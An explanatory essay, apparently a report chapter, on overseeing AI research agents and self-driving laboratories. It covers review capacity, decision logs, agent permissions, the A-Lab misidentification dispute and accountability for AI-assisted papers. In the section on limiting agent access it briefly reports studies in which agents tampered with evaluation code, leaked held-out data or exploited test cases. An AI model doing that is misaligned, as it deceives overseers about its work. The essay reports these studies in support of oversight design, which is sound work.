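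Different models also apply different standards. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 6 of 30 papers for integrity, while a second judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Each was highly consistent when it judged the same paper again. Running one model twice is therefore a weak check. A group would learn more by having people read the papers that two models disagree on.

Tests by a system's own developers need particularly careful interpretation. Brain Researcher's automated review accepted none of 16 invalid cases, but this result is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to 19%. Chen and colleagues assembled these cases after they found the scoring error and added a check for it. They say the test measures consistency on standard examples, not how often flawed claims get through in real research.

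### More output than people can review

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, use the term "consumption bottleneck" for AI producing work faster than a team can evaluate it. They asked 12 applied AI researchers, in three teams of four, to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes with any of several AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

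Two teams said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Team members also worked in private AI sessions, which made it harder for colleagues to evaluate the tools' output. Every team said it would prefer to work through the stages in order instead of in parallel.

The 27 blanks don't prove that nobody checked the outputs. Some people may have decided privately, and the observers may have been too busy to write everything down. The study also had no teams working without AI or with more time, so it can't separate the effects of AI and the deadline. The study makes the bottleneck plausible but can't show how common it is.

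HLER produces a manuscript in at most 25 minutes, so it could produce nearly 30 overnight. If a careful review takes four hours, one person would need about three weeks to review them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that software teams face the same limit on review time.

A group can start from its reviewers' time instead:

runs per week ≤ review hours per week ÷ hours per review.

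With eight hours a week for review, the group should let the agent write two manuscripts a week. It can raise that number by rejecting weak plans early and using automatic checks to return faulty work before a person reads it. When the queue is full, the software should stop starting new runs. Sankaran and Banerjee also suggest limiting unreviewed output, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

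### What to record for each decision

A log that lists steps in order isn't enough when a model chooses between them. Alnasir points out that knowing task B followed task A doesn't explain why the workflow ran B and not C. He wants the record to include at least the model version, the input, the rule or threshold and the resulting choice, and possibly the model's confidence. A group that uses gates should also record the alternatives, who decided and why. A record for the missing incomes might look like this.

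| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | How to treat the 23% of observations without an income |
| Model version | Exact model name and release, with the instructions it received |
| Inputs | Version 3 of the sample file, and a table of missing incomes by occupation |
| Rule or threshold | Ask a person before any exclusion of more than 2% of the sample |
| Alternatives | Drop the observations, estimate the incomes, or choose a question that doesn't need income |
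| Model's choice | Drop the observations |
| Approver | The researcher's name, with the date and time |
| Outcome and reason | Rejected: most of the missing incomes belong to the self-employed, so dropping them would change whom the result describes |

The reviewer's reason for a decision is the most useful entry for judging later whether the checkpoint worked. If the record contains only the word "approved", readers can't distinguish a researcher who spent an hour on the material from one who clicked without opening it. A reason that mentions something specific in the material is better evidence of a real review, although a reviewer can write one carelessly or ask a model to write it. A stronger test is to plant errors in the material and see whether reviewers catch them.

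The record must also include failures. When Brain Researcher repairs a failed run, it adds the repair to the record and keeps the original failure. But the record can have gaps, because its completeness depends on which of the system's tools the agent used. It is safer to have separate software write the record somewhere the agent can't edit it.

Published systems often omit this kind of evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of the 24 systems it examined had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces. A reviewer who has only the code can't check what the system did in the run behind a particular claim. Only 38% of the systems reported any method for checking that their findings were new, though this figure is less certain because the survey's two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

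### Limiting what an agent can reach

A gate works only if the agent can't bypass it. A read-only folder protects the raw data even if the agent ignores an instruction not to change it. Brain Researcher's operators can restrict the system's access to folders, tools and the network, and limit how long a task may run. Some analyses also require a specific approval phrase. By default, the service that the language model connects to can't run analyses directly. It returns instructions, and a separate program carries them out, often inside a container that limits access to other files. If a tool needs wider access, the system keeps a more detailed log.

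For the survey, the agent would be able to write only to its own folder. The group could also let it download software packages from an approved source but not upload anything. The group would set a spending limit in its cloud provider account, where the agent can't change it. The agent would also have no access to the log, the planted errors or the code that scores its work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite 2026 studies in which agents tampered with evaluation code, leaked held-out data or exploited test cases when a task was impossible.

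These permissions should match the approved plan and expire with it. If the researcher gives the agent network access to download one dataset, the software should withdraw that access when the download finishes. Otherwise the agent will gradually accumulate more permissions than anyone would have granted at once.

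## Handing over control in physical laboratories

Limits on files, spending and network access protect data well, but they can't reverse a physical action such as heating a powder or using a reagent. The survey researcher, by contrast, can restore her raw file and build the sample again.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions the software commanded, those that occurred and those the instruments measured. Suppose a program sets a furnace to 900 °C, but a worn sensor reads 40 degrees too high. The furnace stops heating at 860 °C, the log shows 900 °C, and the group draws a conclusion about a temperature it never tested. There is no error message because no program has failed. An odd result could equally come from the specimen, a drifting instrument or the measurement itself.

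Repeating a measurement to find the cause of a problem takes instrument time and may change the specimen through radiation, contact or sampling. Failed experiments can also leave misleading gaps in the data. For example, if melted samples stick to their containers and the robot can't recover enough powder to measure, the results will include hardly any of them. A model that learns from those results may then keep proposing temperatures that cause melting.

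How much control a laboratory can hand over depends on how easily it can replace the material. If a run spoils a batch of cheap oxide powder, the laboratory loses a few grams and a place in the furnace, but a spoiled biopsy may be the only one the patient can give. A group could reasonably let the same robot and software process the powder unattended overnight but require a person to approve every step on the biopsy.

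### The loop of a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software predicts results, proposes experiments and updates its predictions, while automated equipment carries out the experiments (NC State, *SDL Futures Workshop Report*, 2025). Researchers at three American national laboratories have built such laboratories for materials research, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. One is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders. The table shows the A-Lab's loop as described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023).

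| Step | Machines and software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | Filter a database of computed compounds | Set the filters and pick targets with available ingredients |
| Propose recipes | Suggest up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with published work, and a temperature | None |
| Prepare samples | Weigh, mix and dry the powders | Load powders, vials and crucibles, and refill them |
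| Heat | Load up to eight samples into each of four furnaces and hold them at temperature for four hours | Fix faults |
| Measure | Grind each product and scan it with X-rays for eight minutes | Clean the sample holders |
| Identify the product | Compare the scan with known and predicted compounds | Analyse the scan by hand if the automatic fit is poor |
| Decide what to do next | Stop if the target makes up more than half of the product, otherwise try another recipe | None |
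| Confirm | None | Refit the scans by hand after the campaign |

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. When the first recipes for a target failed, the software identified which pairs of substances had reacted and chose ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful reactions. This raised the yield of one calcium iron phosphate by about 70%. The method improved the yield of nine targets in total, including six that the earlier recipes hadn't produced.

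The equipment fault rate averaged 3.9% over a year and a half. If each of the three stations had a fault on 3.9% of samples, about 11% of samples would be affected by at least one fault. People can repair one station while the others keep working, so a fault doesn't have to stop the campaign, but someone has to be close enough to make the repair.

### How the A-Lab identified its products

In the first version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, the A-Lab team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds, a success rate of 71%. A long dispute followed over the word "novel" in the title and the software's identification of the products.

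The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. Each new pattern was classified by a vote among 100 copies of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off, to determine which compounds were present. A second program then ran a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

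The software had no measured X-ray pattern for any target, so it used patterns calculated from predicted structures. The database describes these structures as ordered, with every element in its own fixed positions. In many real crystals, two metals share the same positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The ordered and disordered forms can have almost identical patterns, so if the disordered form is already known, a good match with the predicted pattern doesn't show that the laboratory has made anything new.

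### What outside crystallographers found

Soon after the paper appeared in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X (Chemistry World, 2024). He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a fuller examination, published in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It discussed the original 41 products and two more that the A-Lab team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In 36 of these 43 products, the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those 36.

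| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was so poor that it couldn't identify the compound | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered form was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but others had already reported the compound | 3 |

Five of the claimed compounds contained lead, antimony and another metal, and are related to the ancient pigment Naples yellow. For the one with tin, the predicted ordered structure has almost the same calculated diffraction pattern as a known disordered compound. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with that known compound and tin oxide.

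The data were clearer for another sample. The predicted ordering of magnesium and nickel should have raised one peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the strongest peak. The measured peak was much lower than predicted, which is evidence against the ordering.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, and they didn't claim their own fits were definitive. But a critic who argues that a known compound explains the data equally well needs less evidence than someone who claims to have discovered a new one.

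### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He had "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what people could do outside it. This is a fair defence of the experiment but a weaker one of the discoveries, because working without human help does not make a misidentified compound new.

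In their 2026 *Author Correction* in Nature, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "novel" they meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then refitted the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive, so the corrected success rate is 63%. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials, and its methods section notes that earlier publications had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

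The 36 confirmed successes and the 36 samples in the critics' table are different sets. The critics' table includes the removed compound and the two samples that people reheated, none of which count towards the corrected total. The correction also doesn't require a sample to consist mostly of the target compound.

Szymanski and colleagues at the A-Lab and their critics can both be right about many samples. The A-Lab team counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, so a powder can meet that definition even if the critics classify it as a long-known material. The two groups still disagree about other samples. The critics explained some patterns as mixtures of known compounds, but the A-Lab team could not fit them satisfactorily without including the target.

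### When one chain makes the sample and judges it

The A-Lab's software chose the recipe, directed the synthesis and judged whether it had worked. The prediction and the judgement both relied on the assumption that the structures were ordered, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the problem. Every step ran as designed, as it did in the survey script that treated the code 99 as years of schooling.

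A false success could also affect later experiments. Once the software estimates that a target makes up more than half of a sample, it stops looking for a better recipe. It also stores the reactions it has inferred and uses them to rule out recipes without testing them, which can shrink the search by up to 80%. A misidentified substance could therefore lead it to rule out a good recipe, although the published results don't establish that this happened.

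Adding a person to the workflow isn't necessarily enough. When an automatic fit was poor, the A-Lab team analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes replaced the ordered structure with a disordered one. The critics' table lists this as the second problem. The team had recognised the disorder but still counted the result as a success, and apparently nobody asked whether the disordered material was already known.

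A better check than the original analysis would use a reviewer who did not design the system and who tries to explain the diffraction pattern with known compounds before accepting a new one. Some claims also require a different measurement. X-ray diffraction can hardly distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, so even the best expert could not tell from the same scan whether their atoms are ordered in the crystal.

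This needn't slow the laboratory much. The robots carried out 353 experiments, but these led to only about 40 claims. If an expert needed two hours to refit each pattern, she could check every claim in two working weeks. The group would also want to check a random sample of the failures, because otherwise she would never see a target that the software had overlooked.

The same confusion has since arisen over a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which Microsoft presented as a prediction of its MatterGen model. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* identifies it as a material that chemists first described in 1971 and that was in the model's training data. Searching the training data for disordered equivalents would be a sensible first check, but it can't find compounds that aren't in that data.

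### Robin and people at the bench

On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on two AI systems for biology. Both systems proposed experiments, and people carried them out. Neither system controlled any laboratory equipment.

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory. It combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe the process as follows:

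1. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so.
2. People tested ten of the drugs on cells.
3. Robin analysed the data, picked out one drug that worked and proposed measuring how it changed gene activity.
4. People did that experiment, and Robin found increased activity in a gene that helps the cells to remove fats.
5. Robin proposed more drugs, and people tested them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

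By this account, Robin chose all the hypotheses and experiments, did all the analysis and made the main figures. According to Clinical Laboratory International, human analysts using the same raw data later confirmed its conclusions. Repeating the analysis can't reveal a problem in the experiment itself, such as unhealthy cells, which the people at the bench were better placed to notice.

The project took two and a half months from the idea for Robin to the submitted paper, so the approach can be fast. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how much time Robin saved or whether specialists would have chosen better drugs. Ripasudil's effect on cells doesn't establish that it helps patients, and The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse acknowledged the drug needs further validation. Robin used o4-mini and Claude 3.7, according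 to Nature Asia (2026), so we can learn little from the results about what current models would do in its place.

### Co-Scientist and its expert filters

Google's Co-Scientist also proposes hypotheses, but experts take part at more points. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a scientist writes a research goal and any constraints. Agents then generate hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. Winning hypotheses gain points on the Elo scale used in chess. The scientist can add ideas or redirect the search at any time.

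Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' Elo scores rose with more computing time. On 15 difficult goals, the hypotheses eventually scored higher than the best guesses of the experts who had set the goals. But the scores came from Co-Scientist's own rating system, so here too the system was rating its own output. Experts provided a more independent check on 11 of the goals by ranking Co-Scientist against three language models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist came first overall, with an average rank of 2.36. The preference was slight, since the average across the four systems must be 2.5 if the experts allowed no ties.

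The laboratory tests are stronger evidence, but people shaped all three of them. For acute myeloid leukaemia, experts selected among the proposed drugs before anyone tested them on cells. For antibiotic resistance, researchers asked the system about a mechanism they had already discovered but not published, and it proposed the same explanation. The match is impressive, but the researchers had picked a question they knew had an answer.

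The third test concerned liver fibrosis, or scarring. In a related experiment, Gary Peltz of Stanford asked Co-Scientist for three existing drugs and chose two himself. Two of Co-Scientist's three worked on human liver cells and neither of his did, according to Google DeepMind (2026). If the five drugs were divided at random into a group of three and a group of two, both effective drugs would land in the group of three 30% of the time. The result is encouraging but can't show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz, who had picked drugs that were already prominent in the fibrosis literature.

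Nature Asia reports that both teams stress a scientist would always be in the loop, but both papers also call for closer links to automated laboratories. At present, somebody has to order the drug, prepare the cells and decide that the experiment is worth doing. These manual steps act as an unintended check on which experiments are run. A group that connects such a system to a robot should replace them with an explicit approval, or the check will disappear without anyone having decided to remove it.

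### Beamlines and shared instruments

A wrong action can do more harm at a large facility such as a synchrotron, which produces intense X-rays for many research groups, because one fault can interrupt everybody's work. Still, Xu and colleagues cite a campaign in which software mapped the structures of a polymer material by X-ray scattering at a synchrotron without direct human intervention. On Mars, an instrument on the Perseverance rover analyses its data as they arrive and measures interesting spots for longer.

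In both cases, the software chose what to measure within limits set by people. This gave it much less authority than control of the accelerator that supplies the beam would. Even well-chosen measurements don't guarantee a sound conclusion, because they can improve coverage without establishing what caused the pattern.

If an assistant can change machine settings, a cautious facility would have it write a plan listing every setting it would change, and have an operator approve the plan before anything moves. The facility should then record how long preparation takes with and without the assistant, how many plans the operators correct and how many faults get through. It should judge the time saved alongside the other two figures, because an assistant that halves preparation time may still not be worth using if it causes one extra shutdown a year.

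### Keeping people and equipment safe

The A-Lab team reduced physical risk largely by limiting what the laboratory could attempt. The team excluded radioactive elements, mercury and arsenic, and accepted only compounds that should be stable in air. It also kept the equipment on an isolated network, with only the control computer connected to the internet. These limits don't depend on the software detecting a hazard.

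Other protections work during the experiment. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) lists several, including Chemist Eye, which monitors a laboratory for hazardous conditions, and RobInHood, a robot that works inside a fume hood. The hood keeps vapours out of the room even if the planning software makes a mistake.

According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, Le Cong, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of the laboratory-AI project LabOS, recommends telling an AI system to get human approval for any action outside the protocol. As with file permissions, the equipment itself should enforce this rule by blocking any dangerous action until it receives an approval that the AI can't issue.

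### How much supervision is enough

Most researchers in this debate want people involved somewhere, but they disagree about how often. R&D World describes a framework for synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, published in *SLAS Technology*. Under this framework, AI agents would design an organism, build it, test it and learn from the result. Its creators consider fully blind automation ethically unacceptable and want a human checkpoint at every transition between these stages, even at the highest level of autonomy. People would also keep the final say over hypotheses.

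Approval at every transition would probably catch errors that a single check at the end would miss, but a project can need hundreds of cycles. With 200 cycles and four transitions in each, a researcher would have 800 approvals to give. At ten minutes each, they would take her more than three working weeks. As with the survey's 300 regressions, approving similar designs as a batch would leave her more time for the unusual ones. The framework is conceptual, and its developers haven't tested either arrangement.

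Developers of autonomous laboratories tend to see manual steps as limitations to remove. Szymanski and colleagues emphasise that the A-Lab needed minimal human intervention, and they propose automating the regrinding and repeated heating that people had to do by hand. Automating those steps makes sense because the work is repetitive, the A-Lab team has shown that regrinding and reheating help, and extra robot time costs little compared with a researcher's. But the A-Lab's main problem was interpreting its results, which more automation of the furnace wouldn't have fixed.

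Cong takes a position between these two. He thinks self-driving laboratories are a bad idea, but he would let AI handle routine execution while people set objectives and constraints, govern risks and interpret results. He compares this to a self-driving car whose passenger chooses the destination, and cites a crash rate for self-driving cars 68% below that of human drivers. The analogy suits execution better than science as a whole, because a crash is obvious but a misidentified powder looks like a success until somebody checks it. Cong's division of labour allows for this by leaving interpretation to people.

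Da Silva and colleagues think it matters more whether people remain meaningfully engaged than how many are in the loop. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators to handle the rare, difficult failures while eroding the skills they need to do so. In a laboratory, those skills include knowing how a pipette feels when something is wrong, which students may never learn if robots do the bench work.

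Their remedies are mostly institutional. Researchers would register a system's design, training data and validation plan before an important campaign, journals would use checklists for AI-assisted work, and funders would ask applicants how they had built in human oversight. Registration would have suited the A-Lab, because the team would have had to define "novel" and "success" before seeing any products. None of these measures would teach students to handle powders, but a laboratory could do so by having them repeat a few of the robot's syntheses by hand each month. This would also give the laboratory an independent check on the robot.

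The article is an opinion piece with uneven evidence. It contrasts the A-Lab with a supposedly separate success in which people validated the results, but the paper it cites for that success has the A-Lab paper's original title and many of the same authors. That example shouldn't count as independent support for human oversight.

### Why bioprocess laboratories have automated less

Bioprocess laboratories develop ways to make medicines and other products with living cells. Most of their automation is still at level 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, according to a review that The Medicine Maker summarises. Cells vary more than powders do, experiments are harder to repeat exactly, and safety rules and regulators require substantial human oversight.

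Scale is another obstacle. Self-driving laboratories have worked with about 1 to 250 millilitres, while pilot plants and factories use about 50 to 200,000 litres, at least 200 times as much. Processes behave differently at larger volumes, so the conditions an AI system finds best in a small vessel may be wrong for the factory, where a failed batch costs far more.

The review recommends hybrid laboratories. Robots and AI would run a core of routine work at levels 3 to 5, including building and growing strains, taking samples and measuring products by how much light they absorb. People could still do more specialised analyses, such as measuring all of a cell's proteins, without changing the core. The system would keep auditable logs and stop for a person whenever a measurement fell outside its expected range.

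That last rule uses people's time well and should catch contaminated cultures and many broken sensors. It wouldn't catch a plausible reading that was misinterpreted, which was the A-Lab's problem. A laboratory that adopts the rule should therefore also pick some normal-looking samples at random and measure them by a different method.

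## Settling who is accountable

Even in a workflow with good gates and regular audits, a wrong result will occasionally be published. People then ask who was responsible, which can mean who caused the error, who is to blame for it, who has to answer for it, or who is legally liable, and these may be different people.

### One wrong result

Suppose the survey group publishes a finding that schooling makes almost no difference to the jobs rural women get. The agent's cleaning script had read 99, the code for "no answer", as years of schooling, which hid the real differences. A postdoc approved the sample at a gate after reading the agent's list of exclusions. The list was accurate but didn't mention the 99s, because the agent hadn't excluded anyone over them. The principal investigator approved the paper. Two years later, a student at another university finds the mistake. By then, a provincial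 government has cited the paper in a decision to close evening classes for women.

The agent and all the people involved helped to cause the error. Causing something requires no fault or understanding. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but can't yet make moral decisions, so any blame falls on a parent who should have been watching. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it, is capable of moral choice and had a relevant duty. The postdoc meets all three conditions. Still, it would be harsh to blame him if he had ten minutes for the review and no access to the raw data.

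Accountability, the duty to answer for a result, comes with a role. The principal investigator has to explain the result, share the code and correct the paper, even if no reasonable check would have found the mistake. The A-Lab's team answered for its claims when it refitted its X-ray patterns by hand and published a correction. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald, 2026), however, makes responsibility for an outcome a condition of being accountable for it. That seems too narrow for a research group, because readers need the correction whether or not anyone deserves blame.

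Legal liability depends on contracts and national law, so the last column of the table gives only the usual pattern.

| | Part in causing the error | To blame? | Has to answer for | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Chose the agent, placed the gates, approved the paper | Yes, if she skipped an obvious test or gave the postdoc too little time | The whole paper, including its correction | Usually acts for her employer, but may face a misconduct inquiry |
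| Postdoc at the gate | Approved the sample | Only if he could have found the error and didn't do the checks he had agreed to | What he checked and why he approved | Rarely liable in person for an honest mistake at work |
| University | Allowed the agent's use and set workloads | Yes, if it offered the tool without training or support | Investigating complaints and informing the funder | Usually holds the grant and the supplier's contract, so claims tend to start here |
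| Supplier | Built the model that misread the code | Yes, if it knew of the fault and kept quiet | Known faults and changes to the model | Depends mainly on the contract, which may exclude such losses |

A shared facility that had made the measurements would answer for its instruments, but not for the conclusions that the group drew from them.

Product liability law probably wouldn't help here. The European Union's new directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wrong regression coefficient. If a faulty agent injured somebody in a laboratory, the supplier could be liable.

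### Why journals don't accept AI authors

Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several journal papers named it as a co-author. The following February, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, responded by ruling out AI authors because AI tools can't take responsibility for a paper. The tools also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, because they aren't legal entities. COPE requires people who use them to disclose in the methods section which tool they used and how, and holds them fully responsible for the content, including any part the tool produced.

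The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a similar policy, which it expanded in January 2026. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors shouldn't list an AI tool as an author or cite it as one. They have to check its output for accuracy, credit the right sources and disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

COPE wrote its policy when AI mostly meant chatbots. In a review published online in *Frontiers in Genetics* in September 2026, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock conclude that agents that can design and run a study don't deserve different treatment. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work, which requires understanding one's duties and having an internal motivation to fulfil them. In their view, there isn't enough evidence that current agents have the traits this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness, a personal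 history and emotions like guilt. An author must also consent to publication, which they argue an agent can't do for the same reasons. They also object to the label "AI scientist", because a scientific community depends on members who share its values and can be trusted to keep to them.

Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether machines could have moral understanding, and that some set a lower standard. But even if an agent understood its duties, two practical problems seem sufficient reason not to accept AI authors for now. The student who found the error might write to it two years later and discover that the supplier had withdrawn that version. A journal would also have no effective way to penalise the agent.

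The people who use the agent then have three duties: to oversee it, to disclose what it did and to answer for the research.

Resnik and colleagues recommend overseeing the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoc, who will make some mistakes and needs critical feedback. This is a good guide to how much attention to give, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, so its users may not have the several years a supervisor has to learn a student's strengths.

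Disclosure should cover the system's name, model, version and training data, and exactly what it contributed. Researchers often can't describe a commercial model's training data because the supplier hasn't published it, but they can always describe the contribution. If the survey paper had stated that an agent wrote the cleaning code and that a person reviewed only the exclusions, the student would have known where to look.

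Answering for the research includes responding to questions, sharing data and code, correcting the paper and facing any allegation of misconduct. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. But the rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and misreading a survey code is normally an honest error. The charge would be more plausible if the agent had invented data and nobody had looked at it. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that a case like that would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on distinguishing reckless use from merely negligent use.

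Resnik and colleagues raise a related problem in their earlier paper. An AI system has no intentions, so people could label all its mistakes as honest errors. An inquiry can avoid this by judging the user instead, based on what she knew about the agent's faults and what she did about them.

### Authors who can't answer for the whole paper

The best argument against excluding AI systems from authorship comes from *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024), which accepts that AI systems can't answer for a paper but points out that many human co-authors can't either. The ICMJE criteria require every author to contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or review the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all of it. In a large medical study, a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor at one hospital can't vouch for the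 data from another. Sometimes nobody can check the whole paper. If journals accept these people as authors, they can't consistently exclude an AI system for failing the same test.

Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop the accountability requirement and credit every substantial intellectual contribution, in which case some AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could apply the criteria strictly, which would disqualify many human authors and leave some papers with no authors. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution, which most current authors can do and AI systems can't.

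A few people have tried the first option. Agents4Science, a 2025 online conference, asked for AI systems as first authors and people as co-authors. According to Undark, reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl without knowing that Carl was an AI system. Carl had varying amounts of human help.

Listing the AI system as an author has one advantage: it is honest about who did the work. If an agent does nearly everything and a person just reads the manuscript, naming only the person gives her credit she hasn't earned. Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. HLER comes close to it. Its user picked one of eight questions and approved the manuscript at the end, so she would struggle to show that she contributed substantially to the design.

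Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then contribute more from the start. If it's too late for that, somebody could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. They admit that late additions are not ideal, but an audit would at least improve the paper. Their reply doesn't settle what to do with a sound study that nobody qualifies to sign. It would be more honest to release the study with a full account of the agent's work and a named person who will answer questions than to invent a contribution.

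They also reject Levy's first option. When a faulty fuel pump stops a car, the driver repairs or replaces the pump, and nobody holds the pump accountable. Similarly, researchers should list an agent among their tools so that readers can judge how far to trust the parts it produced. Levy has shown that journals apply their criteria loosely, but that doesn't mean readers can do without someone to ask about the work.

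Levy's third option looks best, though it can leave a mistake that no one answers for. In the survey, one co-author might answer for the sample and another for the regressions, but the mistake arose from how the cleaning code used the codebook, which neither had taken on. One author should therefore also answer for the paper as a whole, at least by finding out what went wrong and correcting it. Levy is right that this duty is too weak to be a criterion for authorship, because a research coordinator could perform it, but it works well as an extra duty for someone who already qualifies.

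Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence. A person can do that for text she didn't write, provided she has examined the evidence. This view weakens the objection, made by some critics of the current rules, that journals can't enforce a ban on AI authors because they can't reliably distinguish AI text from human text.

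Others expect the law to recognise AI systems as it recognises corporations. Resnik and colleagues answer that legal status wouldn't settle the ethical question. They add that corporations have had legal rights in the United States for more than 130 years and still can't be inventors under patent law.

### When nobody could have known

These policies depend on there always being a person who can fairly take responsibility. Andreas Matthias challenged that assumption in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper about machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. When a machine keeps learning in use, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict its behaviour. In that case, neither of them can fairly be blamed, and nor can the machine. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept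 that sometimes nobody is responsible.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a 2026 essay that applies this worry to research agents. It suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI.

In the survey example, nobody predicted that the agent would misread 99. But the group could have predicted that an agent would sometimes mishandle missing values, since people do it too, and the one-line test suggested earlier would have caught the mistake. A group can be blamed for an error if it could have foreseen that kind of error and easily guarded against it, so there is no responsibility gap here.

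If the group had run every sensible test and the agent had then failed in a way that nobody had seen before, nobody would deserve blame. The principal investigator could still investigate the error, explain it and correct the paper, because doing so doesn't require having foreseen it. Matthias's argument is therefore a serious objection to blaming someone, but a much weaker objection to expecting someone to answer for the error.

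In many cases, too many parties could be held accountable. In their February paper, Resnik and colleagues imagine an AI study of how much weight a roof can bear. The study ignores heavy snow, and the roof collapses and kills 50 people. They say we could hold the study's reviewers, the AI's developers or its manufacturer responsible, and conclude that the problem isn't intractable. But each of these parties can blame the others or claim that the system made the decision. In a project across several institutions, there may be nobody with a clear duty to oversee the agent.

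In their later review, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock argue that the people who use an agent must take responsibility because it would be morally indefensible if nobody did. This is a good reason to appoint someone to answer for the result, but it isn't evidence that the person appointed did anything wrong.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the makers and the system's reputation. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

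The postdoc is in this position. The principal investigator can show that the postdoc approved the sample, the university can cite its policy of human review, and the supplier can refer to terms that tell customers to check the output. They could all do this even if nobody had given the postdoc the raw data.

For it to be fair to hold a reviewer accountable, he needs control, time and information.

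Control means that the gate reviewer can reject the sample or stop the run without the principal investigator's consent. He also shouldn't have to worry about losing his next contract if he does. A postdoc may find it hard to reject a result his supervisor wants if she decides whether to renew his contract, so a group could appoint a gate reviewer who doesn't depend on her.

A reviewer who receives ten manuscripts for an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If a careful review takes four hours, whoever set that quota should answer for most of what the reviewer misses.

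He also needs the raw data, the code, the codebook, the record of the agent's decisions and a list of its known weaknesses. Since January 2026, ICMJE (2026) has also recommended that all authors be able to review the data behind the results. When a university works with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. These recommendations apply to authors, but the same access makes sense for anyone at a gate.

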